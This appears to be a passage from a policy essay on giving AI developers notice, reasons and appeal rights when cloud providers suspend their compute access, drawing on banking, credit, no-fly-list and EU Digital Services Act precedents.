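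Parliament's new rules cover open-ended payment service contracts that customers sign on or after April 28, 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) explains that a bank must now give 90 days' notice before ending such a contract, up from two months, with detailed and specific reasons. The bank must also tell customers about any right to complain to the ombudsman, according to a summary by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what regulation costs.

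The rules have two large gaps for an AI company. A bank and a corporate customer can agree not to apply them, according to TLT's *UK strengthen protections against debanking*. British payment law generally protects businesses from such opt-outs only if they have fewer than ten staff. The hypothetical start-up has ten, so it could lose its rights through a clause in the bank's standard contract.

The other gap, as Gherson's *De-banking update* explains, is that the rules do not apply when a bank must close an account to meet its duties on financial crime. A bank therefore has to give reasons for dropping an unprofitable customer, but may not have to when it must act on suspected money laundering. This gives customers the least protection against the most serious accusations. A similar exception for compute could cover most cases in which a provider thinks a developer is dangerous.

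An older British rule handles urgent action better, because it lets a bank act at once but normally requires it to give reasons. A bank that blocks a card or other means of payment because it suspects fraud must tell the customer why, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It can withhold the reasons only if giving them would compromise reasonable security measures or break the law.

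### What an American lender must tell an applicant

US law requires an "adverse action notice" when a lender refuses credit. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who turns a consumer down partly because of a credit report must name the company that supplied it. The consumer can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it, and the company must normally investigate the dispute within 30 days.

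The Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds a right to know the lender's main reasons for denying credit, and it covers businesses as well as individuals. Larger businesses have to ask for the reasons in writing. Under the regulations, a lender must give a specific reason, such as too much existing debt. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

Neither law covers a cloud suspension, but naming the source of the information would help developers. The Singapore company whose data center mistook it for a Chinese-owned firm had to find out for itself that the error came from an outdated commercial database. A notice like the one for credit decisions would have identified the database on the first day, and a duty to investigate would have given the database's owner a deadline for correcting the entry.

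### Why a bank may have to stay silent

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. In Britain, "tipping off" a customer about such a report can be a crime. A launderer who knew about the report could move the money, destroy records or threaten the employee who noticed. Secrecy also protects innocent customers, since a report records only a suspicion and could ruin a business if it became public.

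The bank must keep secret the report and anything that would reveal it, but it can still ask the customer about the transactions, for example by requesting an invoice or the source of a payment. An innocent customer may clear up the suspicion this way without learning how serious it was. If the bank closes the account without asking, the customer has no chance to correct a mistake.

Withholding an explanation can also reveal a secret report. If banks explain every closure except those involving a report, customers who get no explanation can guess that there is one. Giving ordinary customers more reasons makes this problem worse. Using standard wording for all closures would solve it, but would make the reasons useless.

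Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, including cloud providers, to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A provider that suspected a customer of planning a biological attack would have to report it. If a future compute law requires more reports and keeps them secret from the developer, it should limit how long the secrecy lasts. An agency could ask for 30 days and have to justify any extension, so that the developer would eventually learn of the report even if the investigation found nothing.

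### Proposals for compute

Egan and Heim want the US government to be able to order a cloud provider to pause or end service to any customer that breaks their scheme's rules. Providers would report customers that match official "high-risk" profiles and could face substantial penalties for deliberately failing to comply. The scheme's high threshold, which the government would review regularly, would spare smaller developers, and its bar on access to customers' code and data would protect privacy. However, the scheme provides no notice, reasons or appeal for a customer that loses access.

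Such rights would fit into the scheme quite easily. Egan and Heim suggest that a company whose funding is unclear might have to explain the source or lose its compute, which already gives it a chance to answer. They also want alerts when a customer reaches, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks in time. The provider could send the same alerts to the customer. A developer whose steady training run would reach the threshold on day 60 would then be alerted on days 30 and 48, leaving at least 12 days to produce its documents.

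Providers would also keep records of the customers they refused. Egan and Heim want these records for investigations and to prove compliance, but an auditor could use them to look for mistakes.

The Constitution would probably require some procedure for a government order against a named American developer, even if Congress wrote none. But Congress would need to pass a law to give developers appeal rights when a provider decides on its own to refuse them.

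In 2022 the Carnegie Endowment recommended that governments clearly define the criteria and procedures for requiring a provider to deny or suspend service, and create easy ways for customers to seek redress if they suspect bias. It also suggested that providers invite public comment before changing their content policies. Public comment could expose a bad rule before anyone loses an account over it, but it would not help a customer whom the provider mistook for someone else.

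*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further than account checks and describes hardware that could shut down a large cluster of chips, remotely or automatically, when a training run exceeds a limit. An automatic shutdown leaves no time for a hearing beforehand. If the hardware measured the run incorrectly, or counted two separate projects as one, the developer would depend on how fast someone could correct the mistake.

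Any right of appeal for compute customers will face three objections: giving reasons shows evaders what to hide, reviews cost money, and delay gives a dangerous customer time to do harm. How serious these objections are depends on how the appeal process is designed.

### Reasons with the sensitive parts withheld

The risk that disclosure will help people evade detection depends on what raised the suspicion. The table separates the accusation from the method of detection for four kinds of suspicion.

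| What raised the suspicion | What the provider can tell the customer | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company it believes is in control, and the database that reported this | Very little |
| Login from abroad | The country and the date | How many such logins set off an alert |
| Unusual computing | The period, and that the use did not match the stated purpose | The measurements and the cut-off |
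| Warning from an agency | The type of conduct, if the agency agrees | The source and how the agency learned of it |

Even the ownership reason could help a real front company, which may hide behind a different shareholder once it knows that the provider has found its parent. But it already knew that providers check ownership, because the rules are public. Lenders have a similar worry about applicants who adjust their answers, and US law still requires them to give specific reasons for a denial. An applicant with too much debt mostly has to pay some of it off, which is what the lender wants.

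Repeated attempts are a more serious problem, because someone who opens 20 accounts with stolen cards and gets 20 explanations could work out how the filter operates. A provider could send detailed reasons only to customers whose identity it has verified, and a general notice to everyone else. This resembles the European exception for spam.

Cost and delay are weak objections to giving reasons. The provider can send its reasons when it suspends the account, without delaying the suspension. The alert usually records what triggered it. Some detection software produces only a score, so an employee has to find out what caused it, but the provider should arguably do that anyway before closing a business customer's account.

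The main weakness is that the withheld part of the notice may be what the customer needs in order to respond. An innocent customer should be able to tell from the notice what evidence to send. A customer told "We believe Fund X owns more than half of your shares" would know, but one told only "your account presents a national security risk" would not. The factual letters that Moloney proposes for companies on the Entity List should have to meet the same standard.

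### A deadline for human review

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner and to have humans supervise the answers, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. A compute law could be stricter and require the independent review within three working days that was suggested earlier for the start-up.

This would be cheap to provide to a verified business customer. At an assumed $100 an hour, a reviewer who spent an eight-hour day on the start-up's case would cost $800, about what the start-up pays for 75 minutes of chips. But Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, and spending a day on each would have cost $318 million. Spending fifteen minutes on each would have cost about $10 million. A provider therefore needs a quick check to sort the appeals and a thorough review for those with a real business at stake.

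Fraudsters could still flood the appeals queue. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints, after a warning, from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Cloud providers could do the same, as long as they didn't treat an appeal as unfounded just because the customer had to guess what the accusation was.

A deadline can also produce fast, empty answers. One OpenAI user reported a rejection within ten minutes, which would satisfy almost any time limit. The reviewer should have to say which of the customer's documents they considered and why these did not settle the matter. This would make it harder to copy a rejection from a template and would help a later reviewer see where the first one went wrong.

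As long as the account stays suspended, a review gives a dangerous customer no extra time to use the chips. It is harder to decide what should happen if the provider misses the review deadline. Restoring full service automatically would reward a dangerous customer for submitting so many complicated documents that the review ran late. If the law imposed no consequence, providers could ignore the deadline, as platforms have ignored many requests from Appeals Centre Europe. A refund for each late day, together with limited service, would put pressure on the provider without restoring full access to a customer nobody has checked.

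### An outside reviewer cleared for secret evidence

Some suspicions rest on intelligence that a provider cannot show its customer and may not have seen itself. The closest American parallel is the no-fly list, which bars people from boarding planes because the government thinks they may be a terrorist threat.

A traveler refused boarding could apply to a redress program at the Department of Homeland Security, but the department would neither confirm nor deny that the person was on the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated the due process rights of 13 American citizens and residents. She suggested that the government could give travelers unclassified summaries of its reasons, or disclose the reasons to lawyers with security clearances. Later that year the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

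Since 2015, American citizens and permanent residents have been able to learn whether they are on the No Fly List. They can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, though the government may give little or nothing if it decides national security requires this. They can respond in writing, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. A federal appeals court can then review that decision and read the classified evidence in private. The Ninth Circuit upheld the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a case brought by some of the travelers who had challenged the old one.

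The procedure is therefore a better precedent for giving partial reasons for a decision than for outside review, because officials decide the petition and the first independent person to see the secret evidence is a judge. Travelers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents still get no confirmation, so a similar system for compute might leave out foreign developers.

Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how an independent reviewer could catch mistakes that the affected person can't see. She was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford when an FBI agent put her on the no-fly list in 2004 by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. The mistake came to light about nine years later, during her lawsuit. Ibrahim couldn't have found it because she couldn't see the form. A reviewer with a security clearance who compared the form with the rest of the file would probably have noticed that nothing supported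 it.

The United States has since created a body much closer to this design. The Data Protection Review Court, set up under a 2022 executive order, hears complaints from Europeans about American surveillance. Its judges come from outside the government and have security clearances, and a cleared advocate argues for the person who complained. That person is told only that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy. A developer could accept that answer more easily, because it would at least find out whether its account was restored.

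Using a reviewer with a security clearance largely resolves the objection about evaders, since the developer never sees the sensitive evidence. The cost would also be moderate for government lists. The Treasury and the Commerce Department expect roughly 320 petitions a year. If a panel spent 40 hours on each at $200 an hour, it would cost about $2.6 million a year.

The weak point is speed, because new reviewers can wait months for a clearance, so the government would need a standing panel. Delay could bankrupt a developer, though it would not endanger the public, because the restriction would stay in place. Agencies would also resist a panel that could overrule them on intelligence. Under a compromise, the panel's decision would stand unless the agency's head rejected it in writing, which would at least make a named official responsible for the refusal.

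Most suspensions by cloud providers involve no classified evidence. For a disputed shareholding or a jump in computing use, an independent lawyer or accountant bound to confidentiality would do just as well and could start the same week. The European system of charging the provider when the customer wins might make providers more careful in such cases. But a fee of a few hundred dollars would only get providers to correct mistakes that cost little to fix. It would not sway a provider that faces an expected penalty of $400,000 for serving the wrong customer, as in the invented example about sanctions.

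### Limited service during the review

The other three designs help a developer get its account back, but they don't prevent the damage in the meantime. Limited service can. A provider has many options between full access and a complete block:

- let the customer read its logs and contact support, so that it can gather evidence;
- keep all disks and checkpoints, and stop any countdown to deletion;
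- leave the existing product running for its users, without new jobs;
- let the current training run continue, but block downloads of the weights.

Access to logs and preservation of data carry little risk and should be available in almost every case. For the riskier options, a short calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that the customer is dangerous, *S* the amount that limited service saves an innocent customer each day, and *D* the extra damage that a dangerous one could do each day. Limited service is better than a complete block if

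(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *D*

Suppose limited service would save the start-up $30,000 a day, but would let a dangerous customer do $200,000 of extra damage a day. Limited service is then better if the chance that the customer is dangerous is below 13 percent. If the possible damage were $10 million a day, the chance would have to be below 0.3 percent. If the concern is an unclear shareholding, continuing the run might be justified at the lower damage figure but not at the higher one.

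These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the damage from a future model precisely. But the provider can reduce *D* by letting the training run continue while blocking the download of the finished weights, because a hostile developer benefits from the run mainly if it can take the weights away. If the suspicion proves correct, the provider can keep the weights locked, and the developer has paid for a model it cannot use. A wrongly suspected start-up loses no training time.

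The block on downloads might not fully contain the model, because the start-up's trial product sends answers out of the data center, and someone could use a large number of them to train another model. An attack on other people's computers also does its damage without any download, so a provider that suspects one should stop the jobs immediately and preserve only the data. Limited service does not help a company on the SDN List unless OFAC issues a license, perhaps a general one that lets providers preserve and back up a customer's data during a dispute.

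Providers will also hesitate to offer limited service if they can be punished for it later. American law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report as suspicious, which makes reporting the safe choice even when the suspicion is weak. A compute law that copied only this protection would encourage providers to over-comply. The law should also protect a provider that keeps a customer on limited service, within the deadline and in good faith, even if the customer later turns out to be dangerous.
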